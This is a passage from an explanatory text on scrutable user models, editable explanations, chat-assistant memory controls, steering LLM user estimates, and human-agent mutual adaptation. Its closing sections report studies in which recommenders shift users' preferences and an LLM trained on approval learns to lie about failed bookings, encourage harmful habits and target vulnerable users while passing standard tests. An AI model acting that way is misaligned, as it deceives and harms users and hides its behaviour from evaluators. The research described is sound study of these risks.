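A user model is scrutable if the user can examine it to understand the system's behaviour. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour* (Cheverst, Byun and colleagues, 2005) takes this idea from Kay and colleagues, who held that a user should be able to examine both the information about her in the model and the processes that use the model. They regarded this as a foundation for control over personalisation.

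A scrutable model therefore needs to show the evidence for its conclusions. In the mail assistant, the user might open the entry "sorts hotel bills by trip" and see the four messages it was based on. If she had dragged one of them to Travel by accident, she could remove it from the evidence and leave the others.

Cheverst and colleagues built such a model at Lancaster University for a system that controlled the fan and heater in an office. Sensors recorded temperature, humidity, noise, light and whether the window was open. The program learned rules such as "if the temperature is hot, turn the fan on" from these records and the occupant's use of the devices. The researchers chose decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a series of simple tests, because people can read the resulting rules.

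The program also calculated its confidence in a rule. It used fuzzy categories, in which a temperature can be partly hot and partly mild. In one example, 26°C counted as hot to a degree of 0.75. The rule for hot temperatures contributed 0.75 to turning the fan on and a rule for mild ones contributed 0.01, for a total confidence of 0.76. The program would act only if its confidence exceeded a threshold that the occupant could set.

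When the program suggested something, the occupant could press a button to see the rule behind it and the past readings the rule was based on. She could also ban the rule, write others, or move the boundary between "mild" and "hot". The program learned new rules only when she pressed a "Learn Rules" button, because continuous learning needed too much computing power. This also meant that the rules changed only when she asked.

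Readable rules do not guarantee consistent behaviour. The temperature sensor could be off by about 2°C near 25°C, so the same true temperature might count as hot on one occasion and mild on another. A fan with a single switching point at 25°C could also turn on and off repeatedly. Cheverst and colleagues suggest turning it on above 26°C, turning it off below 24°C and leaving it as it is in between. This stops the repeated switching, but at 25°C the fan may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last.

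### Automatic action or confirmation

Each occupant could decide for each device whether the program should act by itself or ask first. Jameson reports that people differed in the proportion of actions they wanted to confirm. Their reasons could be specific to their own circumstances. One of the researchers let the program turn on her heater without asking but wanted it to ask before turning on the fan, because the fan might blow her papers about. Another user had the opposite preferences.

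An early version asked for permission in a dialog box on the occupant's main computer screen, and users disliked it. Cheverst and colleagues moved the requests to a small separate touch screen, where the relevant button flashed and the occupant could respond or ignore it. The touch screen also helped with data collection, because occupants would not report to the program every time they switched on the fan, but if they used a button on the touch screen, the program could carry out the action and record it at once.

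Jameson's chapter credits the separate screen with a significant improvement in acceptance. The original article says only that the designers made the change in response to feedback, and gives no measurement of acceptance before and after. The system ran for about a month in the offices of four people, all of whom had helped to develop it.

Cheverst and colleagues also gave a questionnaire to 30 people, including these four. Most of the others had seen only a description and screenshots of the system. Three quarters of respondents wanted the system to ask before acting, but 69 per cent wanted to be able to switch between asking and acting automatically. Only 17 per cent liked the idea of starting the system and forgetting about it. Letting users inspect a model's rules does not ensure that most can understand them. In the survey, 69 per cent found explanations in ordinary sentences clear,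 but only 10 per cent found a table of if-then rules clear.

### Explanations that users can edit

A user who learns that the word "invoice" caused the agent to put a bill in the wrong folder still needs a way to correct the agent. In explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction and the user makes corrections in the explanation itself. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out principles for both the explanations and the corrections. Explanations should be sound, meaning that everything in them is true of the underlying model, and complete, without overwhelming the user. Corrections should be reversible and always have an effect, and the resulting changes should be visible even when they are small.

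Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like a mail program and sorts messages into two folders. It gives each folder c a score:

score(c) = Pr(c) × Π_n Pr(w_n | c)^f_n

Pr(c) is the share of the training messages that are in the folder, and f_n is the number of times word n appears in the new message. The program estimates each word's probability from

Pr(w_n | c) = (p_nc + F_nc) / Σ_x (p_xc + F_xc)

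F_nc is the number of times word n appears in the folder's training messages. p_nc is normally 1, so that a word absent from those messages doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. EluciDebug lets the user change p_nc by dragging a bar for the word up or down.

Suppose a bill contains two of the words the program uses, "hotel" and "invoice". With p included, their counts are 4 and 1 for Travel, and 2 and 5 for Receipts, out of 1,000 for each folder. If both folders hold the same number of messages, the scores are in the ratio 4 × 1 to 2 × 5, and Receipts has a probability of 71 per cent. If the user then drags the Travel bar for "hotel" up until its count is 20, Travel's probability rises from 29 to 66 per cent.

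If she had instead labelled the bill as Travel, both of its words would have gained one count in that folder, and the two folders would have scored about the same. The label would also have roughly doubled the weight of "invoice" as evidence for Travel, which she may not have wanted. Editing the word lets her specify which part of the message matters.

If p were fixed, the user's edit would lose influence as training messages accumulated, so EluciDebug raises p in proportion to the word's count. If her habits change, she has to reverse the edit herself.

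The program explains each prediction with a cloud of the words that contributed to it and a chart of the folder sizes. It starts with only ten words to keep the explanation manageable. Arrows show how a correction changed the program's confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed, so the user can see whether an edit meant for hotel bills also affected other messages.

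### Better explanations of the program, with a qualification

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program had to tell messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with only five labelled examples of each. Forty participants used the full program for 30 minutes, and the other 37 spent the same time using a version that offered no explanations and learned only from labelled messages. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging in that folder that the program put there.

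| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of obvious words (out of 8) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Understanding of less obvious words (out of 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Understanding of folder sizes (out of 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

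People who could edit words gained more accuracy from each correction, and the classifier they were using ended up better. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the one from the group without explanations did better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Limiting the classifier to fewer words also reduced its accuracy. With that group's labels, accuracy was 0.94 using all the words and 0.77 using ten.

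The understanding scores come from a test after the main task. Participants saw three messages that a similar program had learned from, then explained how it would classify 12 new ones. Those who had used the explanations scored 52 per cent higher, and about three quarters of the difference came from recognising much more often the influence of words with no obvious connection to the topic. However, only their test sheet included a list of important words like the one in EluciDebug, which may explain some of their advantage.

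The researchers also graded only participants' reasons, not which topic they predicted, since people could guess the topic. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations help people say why a program makes a prediction, but only indirect evidence that people can anticipate its next one. The folder-size chart helped little, and most people in both groups answered none of the questions about it correctly.

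### Reading a language model's estimate of its user

A language model's estimate of the user, if it has one, lies in the thousands of numbers the network computes while processing a conversation, not in a short list of words and counts that could be displayed. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that reads such an estimate and lets the user change it. The dashboard works with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and covers four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

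To find the estimates, they had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users whose attributes they specified. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the network's internal values. A probe for one category, such as "older adult", calculates

p = σ(θ · x), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here x is a list of 5,120 internal values and θ holds the probe's weights. A weighted sum of −1 gives a probability of 27 per cent, and a weighted sum of 2 gives 88 per cent. On conversations not used in training, the best probes identified the attributes with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy.

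To change the estimate, the program adds a vector to the internal values while the model writes its answer:

x′ = x + N · v

The direction v points towards the chosen category, and N sets the strength of the push. For each attribute, the researchers compared answers to 30 questions after pushing the estimate in opposite directions. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the categories for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. Some of the changes were hard to foresee. After the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously suggested some.

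TalkTuner uses one set of probes for the display and another for the controls, because the second set steers the model better. The percentage a user sees and the control she uses therefore involve slightly different directions in the network. Setting "male" to 100 per cent strongly pushes the model towards answers for men, which is not quite the same as correcting a stored fact.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used the chatbot with and without the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, the displayed estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Across all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

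Even a wrong estimate could explain what the chatbot did. One man who kept receiving suggestions for dresses saw on the dashboard that the model had classified him as a woman, and he could then correct the estimate. Nearly half the participants found biased behaviour by changing the settings. For example, three got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.11 on a seven-point scale), but five found it uncomfortable to watch a machine assess them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard helped anyone predict the chatbot's next answer.

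*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the method to 13 attributes and three newer open models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. It compresses the relevant internal values into a smaller user vector. Probes can read the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full set of values. It steers the model by adding the difference between the average vectors of two groups of users.

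Users can't tell from a percentage on a dashboard what led to it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would also show the evidence. If a model had inferred a chronic illness, for example, Latent Mirror might show the user a symptom she had mentioned once in passing, and she could then reject the inference. This would bring something like Kay's scrutability to language models, but it is still a proposal.

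### Memory controls in chat assistants

Chat assistants usually let users control stored text rather than internal values. A new stored note can change later answers, so users need to know when the assistant writes one if they want to predict its behavior.

In about February 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page about ChatGPT's memory, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) compares this claim with 7,051 memory updates from real users. Users had directly commanded only 4.64 per cent of these updates, and ChatGPT made the rest on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) similarly found no detectable command behind 96 per cent of memory entries.

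*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* notes that OpenAI's documentation also discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. The figures describe how memories are created, and a user who can delete an entry afterwards still has some control. But she can use it only after the assistant's history has changed, and only if she checks what was saved.

The main assistants differ in what they let users inspect. In 2025, ChatGPT had a list of saved memories that users could delete one by one, but it also began to draw on past chats, for which there was no such list. Anthropic's Claude kept a written summary that users could read and edit, with a separate memory for each project. Google's Gemini began to draw on past chats by default, though users could turn this off. All three offered a temporary or incognito chat for conversations users did not want remembered.

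How easily users can correct an assistant's memory depends on how that memory works. If memories are kept in a list, a wrong entry is easy to find and delete. A summary is quicker to read, but one sentence may draw on a dozen conversations. If the assistant searches past chats directly, the user has to guess which of them affected an answer.

People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that assistants remembered things wrongly or used them in the wrong context. They wanted to view, edit and delete individual memories, and some asked for timed deletion or for recent memories to be kept separate from long-term ones. They also wanted to see how a memory had influenced an answer. A list of memories can't show that, because an entry may be stored for months without affecting any answer.

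### When the stated reason is not the real one

Asking a language model why it did something is the easiest form of inspection and one of the least reliable. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models often give convincing explanations that don't describe how they reached their answers. If the mail assistant says it filed a bill by sender when it actually used the subject line, the user will predict where it files the next bill less accurately than if it had given no explanation.

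One approach is to use a model simple enough to explain directly. EluciDebug, for example, shows users the same quantities it uses to make its predictions. A neural network is easier to follow when explained as a decision tree, but that explanation describes a different model, which may make a different prediction for the next message.

A developer can also test an explanation by removing "invoice" from a bill and checking whether the assistant still files it under Receipts. TalkTuner's steering experiments similarly change values inside the model. They show that the model's estimate of the user can affect an answer, but they do not prove that the estimate determined any particular answer.

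### The cost of asking and of being in charge

Confirmation requests protect the user from surprises, but they also interrupt her. In research that Cheverst and colleagues review, people generally performed best if they could negotiate when to deal with an interruption, although immediate interruption worked better when timing was critical. The mail assistant could therefore save its questions about newsletters for the end of the day but ask immediately about a boarding pass for that afternoon.

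Control over the timing of changes has drawbacks too. In *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002) had 18 people build lists of interesting talks on a conference website. One version of the site updated its recommendations after every relevant action, and the other did so only when the user pressed a button. People found about as many suitable talks and accepted the same number of recommendations with both versions. With the button, they had only 30 per cent as many updates and left far fewer recommendations unanswered. In the automatic version, an update often replaced a recommendation before they had responded to it.

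Participants did not clearly prefer one version overall. One hated information that appeared automatically, another found it too time-consuming to press the button each time, and a third forgot that the button existed. The most successful participant wanted to switch between the two versions at will. Each person used each version for only seven minutes, so the results describe first impressions. Still, they are evidence against making maximum control the default for everyone. Jameson and Schwarzkopf also mention that users with physical impairments may be unable to operate a keyboard well enough to configure a system, so one that adapts by itself can give them more control overall.

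### Users who never look

Users might not inspect anything, however good the display is. Most people using EluciDebug missed the role of folder sizes, even though the explanation included it. In the office study, more than 60 per cent of respondents strongly favoured seeing the recorded data only occasionally and on request.

Occasional inspection may be enough to correct mistakes that the user notices. If she sees a misfiled bill, she has a reason to open the explanation, and a "Why?" button next to the bill saves her from searching the settings. Kulesza and colleagues argue that people pay attention to an explanation if they can use it to change something. Inspection on request doesn't help with mistakes she never notices. For those, the assistant itself has to point out a change, which brings back the problem of interruption.

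### What remains after a deletion

Deleting a memory may not fully undo what the assistant learned from it, depending on how the assistant stores what it learns. With the Beta counts described earlier, deletion can be exact. If the user removes one mistaken rejection from Beta(3,3), the assistant returns to Beta(3,2) and files the next bill without asking, as it did before.

Notes are harder to separate from their effects. Suppose the assistant saves the note "travels for work", files ten hotel bills under Travel because of it, and adds a second note that hotel bills belong there. If the user deletes the first note, the second note and the ten filed bills remain, and the assistant may use those bills as examples. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it warned that deleting a chat did not erase the memories made from it. An assistant that also searches old chats has the reverse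 problem, because deleting a memory does not delete the original conversation. If a developer has trained the model on the conversation, the weights contain no separate entry to delete.

An assistant could reduce the problem by recording which notes and actions each memory led to and offering to remove or reconsider them together. The user or a developer could then have the assistant process an old hotel bill again without the deleted note. If the bill still goes to Travel, the cause is something else in the assistant's history or weights.

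## When user and agent learn from each other

When a user corrects her assistant, she changes how it behaves, and its new behavior changes her habits in turn. In joint learning, each side is a changing environment for the other, so neither can rely on guarantees that assume a fixed environment.

### Two learners with different conventions

Suppose a user and her mail assistant both file hotel bills. She files the ones that arrive while she is reading her mail, and the assistant files the rest. She wants them all in one folder and doesn't mind which. In the first week she uses Receipts and the assistant uses Travel. Each notices the difference and copies the other's last choice, so in the second week she uses Travel and the assistant uses Receipts. In the third week they swap back, and they keep swapping forever.

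Either rule would work if the other party kept making the same choice. If the user had kept choosing Receipts, the assistant would have switched to it in the second week. Nothing in the example is random, and an onlooker would soon spot the pattern. But if the user expects the assistant to repeat its choice from the week before, she is wrong every week, and the assistant makes the same mistake about her.

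Some randomness in the assistant's choices solves the problem, although it makes each choice harder to predict. Suppose the user still copies the assistant every time, but the assistant switches only half the time, at random. Whenever they disagree, she moves to the folder the assistant has just used, and the assistant has an even chance of staying there. They therefore agree after two rounds on average, and copying then keeps them together.

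More generally, if the user switches with probability u and the agent with probability a, a disagreement ends when exactly one of them switches:

P(agreement in the next round) = u(1 − a) + a(1 − u)

The average wait is 1 divided by this probability. The chance that they settle on the agent's original choice is u/(u + a).

| User switches | Agent switches | Average rounds to agree | Chance of settling on the agent's original choice |
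|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Never agree | – |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2 | 90% |

Two partners who learn at the same speed need at least two rounds on average to agree on a convention, whatever that speed is. They agree much sooner if one learns quickly and the other slowly, but they usually end up with the slow learner's convention. A designer can therefore make an agent easy to anticipate by making it slow to change, but the user then has to do most of the learning.

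The designer controls only how fast the agent learns. A slow agent suits a user who adapts readily, but it takes 5.6 rounds to reach agreement with a user who hardly ever changes her habits. A fast agent would take 1.2. The agent would do better if it could find out which kind of user it has.

### A robot that estimates whether its partner will adapt

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, built a robot that does this. In their example, a person and HERB, the two-armed robot from the reaching experiments, have to carry a table out of a room together. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door works better because it gives the robot's forward sensor a clear view of the door, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer the robot to face away.

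Their Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model represents each way of doing the task as a mode. When the person sees the robot following a different mode from hers, she switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, her adaptability. "Bounded memory" means that she bases her choice on only the last k steps.

The robot can't observe α, so it treats α as a hidden variable with five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If it starts with all five equally likely, it gives the person a 50 per cent chance of switching. Suppose she then sees that the robot disagrees but keeps turning the table her way. The robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Its estimate of the chance that she will switch next time falls to 25 per cent, and to about 17 per cent after a second refusal.

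Whether the robot should insist or yield also depends on how much better its own way is. Suppose, as a simplified example, that facing the door is worth 10, facing away is worth 7.5, and each step of disagreement reduces the final value by 10 per cent. If the person will switch with probability q, one more attempt is worth 9q + 6.75(1 − q), while yielding now is worth 7.5. The robot should insist if q is above one third, so it insists at first and yields after one refusal. If facing away were worth only 5, the threshold would drop to about 0.11, and the robot would hold out until the fourth refusal.

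The real planner makes this calculation over whole sequences of moves. It follows the same policy with everyone, but stubborn partners see the robot give in and flexible partners see it lead.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the planner online with 69 people, who turned a simulated table by clicking buttons. The starting position made the worse goal look closer, and the researchers kept only people who preferred that goal. One group worked with the adaptive robot, a second with a robot that always turned the table towards the better goal, and a third with a robot that learned each person's preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training.

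With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57 per cent) changed to the better goal, compared with 6 of 23 (26 per cent) after cross-training. The difference is statistically significant but rests on few participants. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that never yielded, and no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one. None of the robots explained why it should face the door. Telling people that the robot could see better that way might have persuaded as many, without any contest over the table.

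### Remembering too little, and being remembered

The endless swapping in the filing example also happened with real people. In a pilot study with 30 participants, the researchers set k to 1, so the robot assumed that people considered only the previous step. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's mode at the same time. When the person returned to her original mode, the robot inferred that she had adapted to it, because it had just been using that mode. With k set to 3, the robot could recognise that she was returning to her own preference.

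People remembered the robot's behaviour for longer than three steps. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then passed the robot in a hallway, where the person and the robot each had to choose left or right. The robot started the second task with no memory of the first. Of the people who had refused to adapt to it in the first task, 79 per cent refused again. Many had seen it give way and expected it to do so again. One wrote that HERB "would eventually figure it out". Those who had adapted in the first task had never seen the robot yield, and in the second they split evenly between adapting and refusing.

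These people refused because they had a good mental model of the robot and used it to predict the robot's behaviour and get their way. The robot's user model could not represent this, because it treated adaptability as a fixed trait when the robot's own behaviour was partly shaping it. The effect was weak, however. Adaptability in the first task explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in the second. Some people also refused for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as the custom of walking on the right.

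Greater trust did not make people more flexible either. When 43 people repeated the table task, those who had refused to adapt trusted the robot more after it gave way to them. Only 13 per cent of them then changed their minds, perhaps because success had also made them more confident in their own method.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the same model to tasks in which a person and a robot share control of the robot's movements. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that in shared control, table carrying and hallway crossing, teams did better when both sides adapted than when only the robot did, with similar levels of trust. In all of these tasks, the researchers knew in advance which option was better. A mail assistant rarely knows this, so if it insists on Travel, it may be wrong.

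### Learning by swapping roles

Cross-training comes from human teams, whose members sometimes do each other's jobs to learn what their colleagues need from them. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted it for a task in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling starts, and others want the robot to drill each one as soon as it is in.

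The training alternates between two phases in a virtual environment. In the forward phase, both do their normal jobs, and the robot updates its estimate of how likely the person is to make each move. In the rotation phase, the person does the robot's job. Whenever she takes an action a in situation s, the program raises that action's reward by a constant r:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r

The robot then calculates a new policy from the updated rewards and probabilities. In the forward phase, it learns what the person will do. In the rotation phase, it learns what she wants it to do, while she learns what the robot's job is like.

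Nikolaidis and Shah measured progress with the entropy rate, here applied to the robot's uncertainty about the person. If training raises the probability that the person places the next screw on the left from 50% to 90%, the entropy of that step falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. After training, they also asked each person what the robot should do at each step and calculated the share of answers that matched the robot's policy.

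An experiment with 36 people compared cross-training with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the person rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot always started with a policy that clearly differed from what the person wanted. Cross-training did better on both measures. When the teams later carried out the task with a real robot, the person and robot in cross-trained teams spent 71 per cent more time moving at the same time. The people in these teams also spent 41 per cent less time idle and trusted the robot more.

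The researchers asked for the person's wishes after training, so a better match between those wishes and the robot's policy may mean that the robot learned them or that the person came to prefer the robot's way. The difference hardly matters for predictability, since she can foresee the robot's next move in either case, but it matters a good deal if her original way was better. The researchers cite earlier findings that human teams did better with similar mental models than with more accurate but less similar ones.

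Cross-training requires less prior knowledge than the adaptation model, which has to start with a list of modes and a value for each. But it cannot plan to change the person's mind, which probably explains why fewer people switched to the better goal in the table experiment. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, suggests another use for the entropy measure. Once the person and the robot have converged, an unexpected move by the person may be a mistake, and the robot could watch for it.

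### What people mean by praise and criticism

The simplest way to teach an agent is to tell it whether it has just done well. But an agent that treats each "good" as a reward and tries to collect as many as possible can exploit its teacher. If the user praises the assistant each time it moves a bill into Travel, it could earn more praise by moving the bill out and back in. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central insight of research in this area is that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

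TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone developed in the late 2000s, avoids the loop by predicting the feedback for each action and taking the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead to collect more feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER assumes feedback depends only on the quality of the action, so the same action in the same situation should always get the same feedback, whatever the agent usually does.

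*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't behave this way. Online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In its first two runs, the dog either went straight through the green squares (bad), took a detour around them (all right) or took the shortest permitted route (good). On the third run, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

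Workers rated the first step of the detour against what they had come to expect. The step was identical for everyone, but its average rating was 9.8 among workers whose dog had been bad, −10.8 among those whose dog had been good, and −18.3 among those whose dog had already been taking the detour.

MacGlashan and colleagues represent this kind of feedback with the advantage function, which compares an action with the agent's current policy π:

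A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a and then following the policy, and V is the average value of what the policy would do anyway. Suppose it is worth 0 to leave a hotel bill in the inbox, 6 to ask about it and 10 to file it correctly. The feedback then depends on the assistant's habits:

| What the assistant usually does | Average value | Feedback for asking | Feedback for filing |
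|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bill | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Leaves it half the time, files it half the time | 5 | +1 | +5 |
| Files the bill | 10 | −4 | 0 |

The user praises the assistant for asking when this is an improvement and criticises it once asking has become a step backwards. She also stops praising correct filing once she takes it for granted. Her feedback would be inconsistent with a model in which the same action always gets the same rating. If the assistant counts her silence as a rating of zero, its estimated rating for filing will fall, and it may stop filing correctly even though she is happy with that behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues report an example of this unlearning in a robot trained with TAMER.

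Their alternative, COACH, uses the feedback f directly to adjust the numbers θ that determine the policy:

Δθ = η · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here η is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing, so the user can stop giving feedback when the agent behaves well. The program must allow for reaction time, because people respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. COACH trained five behaviours on a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback could refer to an action 6 to 24 decisions earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to deep neural networks.

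MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve, provided the feedback follows the advantage function. The user would need to know the agent's policy to give exactly this feedback, but in practice she estimates it by watching the agent. An agent that is hard to predict therefore gets worse feedback. If the actions it favors keep changing from one update to the next, she may be correcting behavior it no longer shows.

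An agent can help by showing what it is about to do. In experiments in the mid-2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. In one version, Sophie looked at the objects she was considering before she acted, so people could see when she was hesitating between several. They gave more guidance when she was uncertain and less when she wasn't. A mail assistant could similarly highlight, briefly, the two folders it is choosing between.

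### Months of mutual learning

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a brain–computer interface takes much longer to learn. The interface measures brain activity and uses a program called a decoder to translate it into commands. The decoder learns which patterns go with which command, while the user learns to produce patterns that the decoder can tell apart. If the developers retrain the decoder after every session, the user has to keep adjusting to its changes, but if they never retrain it, it stays fitted to the patterns she produced as a beginner.

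Serafeim Perdikis and colleagues (2018), in *The Cybathlon BCI race*, followed two people with severe spinal cord injuries who trained for several months for an international competition. They controlled a character in a racing game by imagining movements. The training emphasized the users' learning as much as that of the decoder, the software that translates brain signals into commands. Both participants improved at the race, and their brain signals became easier to tell apart, which is evidence that they had learned and that better software did not fully explain their improvement. With two participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show how often to retrain a decoder.

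Long studies are rare. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed 77 papers published before 2024. Of these, 23 did not report the number of participants, and 15 had fewer than ten. Most of the 77 were laboratory studies, and the reviewers call for research on how joint learning holds up over extended periods.

Learning between user and agent has no agreed name. In the review, 26 papers use "mutual adaptation", 19 "co-adaptation", 17 "co-learning", 13 "mutual learning" and 9 "co-evolution", and some use more than one. Under one proposed distinction, co-adaptation is the first stage of co-learning, in which partners adjust to each other and to the task. In the second stage, they keep what works by communicating about it. In the filing example, the user and the assistant could have stopped swapping in the first week if one of them had said which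 folder it would use next.

Language models can communicate in this way, but they don't necessarily form conventions as people do. People who repeatedly discuss the same thing shorten their descriptions of it, so that "the bill from the hotel in Lisbon" becomes "the Lisbon bill". In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi found that models that handle both text and images did not spontaneously shorten their own descriptions over repeated exchanges. In a 2025 follow-up, Hua, Artzi and a colleague improved models' ability to do this by training them on examples of people shortening their descriptions.

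A convention formed in conversation is also easy to lose. If the assistant's weights are fixed and its software doesn't save the convention, the next conversation starts without it. The user still says "the Lisbon bill", but the assistant may pick the wrong bill.

### How an agent can gain by changing its user

HERB tried to change people's minds to get a table through a door. An agent can also learn to change its user when nobody intended it to. An assistant rewarded for each suggestion its user accepts can earn more by making better suggestions or by making her less choosy, and the reward is the same either way. Similarly, an agent rewarded for predicting its user accurately can improve its user model or lead her to behave more predictably.

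Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this with simulated users of a system that recommends content. The users' preferences shifted gradually in response to what they saw, and with some preferences they chose more consistently than with others. In the simulation, the chance of choosing an item x from a list grows with

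exp(β · match between x and the user's preferences)

A higher β makes choices more consistent. If a list has two items, one with a match of 1 and the other with a match of 0, a user with a β of 1 picks the better match 73 per cent of the time, and a user with a β of 4 picks it 98 per cent of the time. Engagement is the match of the item she picks, so it averages 0.73 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The recommender can therefore raise engagement without improving its recommendations, by moving her towards preferences with a high β.

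The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They scored each user's choices by her preferences at the time, by the preferences she started with, and by those she would have developed with random recommendations. The last column gives the results when they included all three scores in the long-term recommender's objective:

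| Choices scored by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender's users were the most engaged, but what they chose had no value to them by their original standards. The recommender had concentrated their preferences in one small region. The short-sighted recommender also did this, but to a lesser degree, so preventing an agent from planning ahead reduces the problem without removing it.

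The changed objective largely prevented the shift but lowered engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might not accept. The objective also relies on a debatable idea of which changes are safe. Someone who uses a music service for years may be glad that her taste has changed, but an objective that favours her original preferences discourages such changes. Random recommendations only roughly approximate how her taste would have developed on its own.

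A real company can't observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a user model on past choices and used it to estimate the scores. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly. But for an unmodified long-term recommender trained on this user model, the estimated total was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. The error made the more manipulative system look better than it was. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the results show that this incentive can lead to manipulation, but not how often it does in real products.

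By the usual measures, the user and the recommender both become more predictable in this simulation. The recommender can forecast the user's choices, and she can easily guess what it will show her next.

### Training on users' approval

Language models can learn to manipulate users for approval even when very few users are susceptible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

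Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a destructive habit and rated encouragement highly, so the model learned to encourage them.

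The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and treated the others properly. A simplified calculation shows why. If ordinary users approve only of sound advice and the vulnerable 2 per cent only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 per cent approval, while one that gives each group what it approves of gets 100 per cent.

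Outsiders will find it hard to predict how such a model behaves. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a tester who tries the model with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable ones. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users. A vulnerable user, however, can predict the model easily, because it will support whatever she already wants to do.

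The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about the tickets and began to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was worse at detecting.

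All the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. This limitation affects the booking result least, because real users can't see a failed tool call either.

### Memory and flattery

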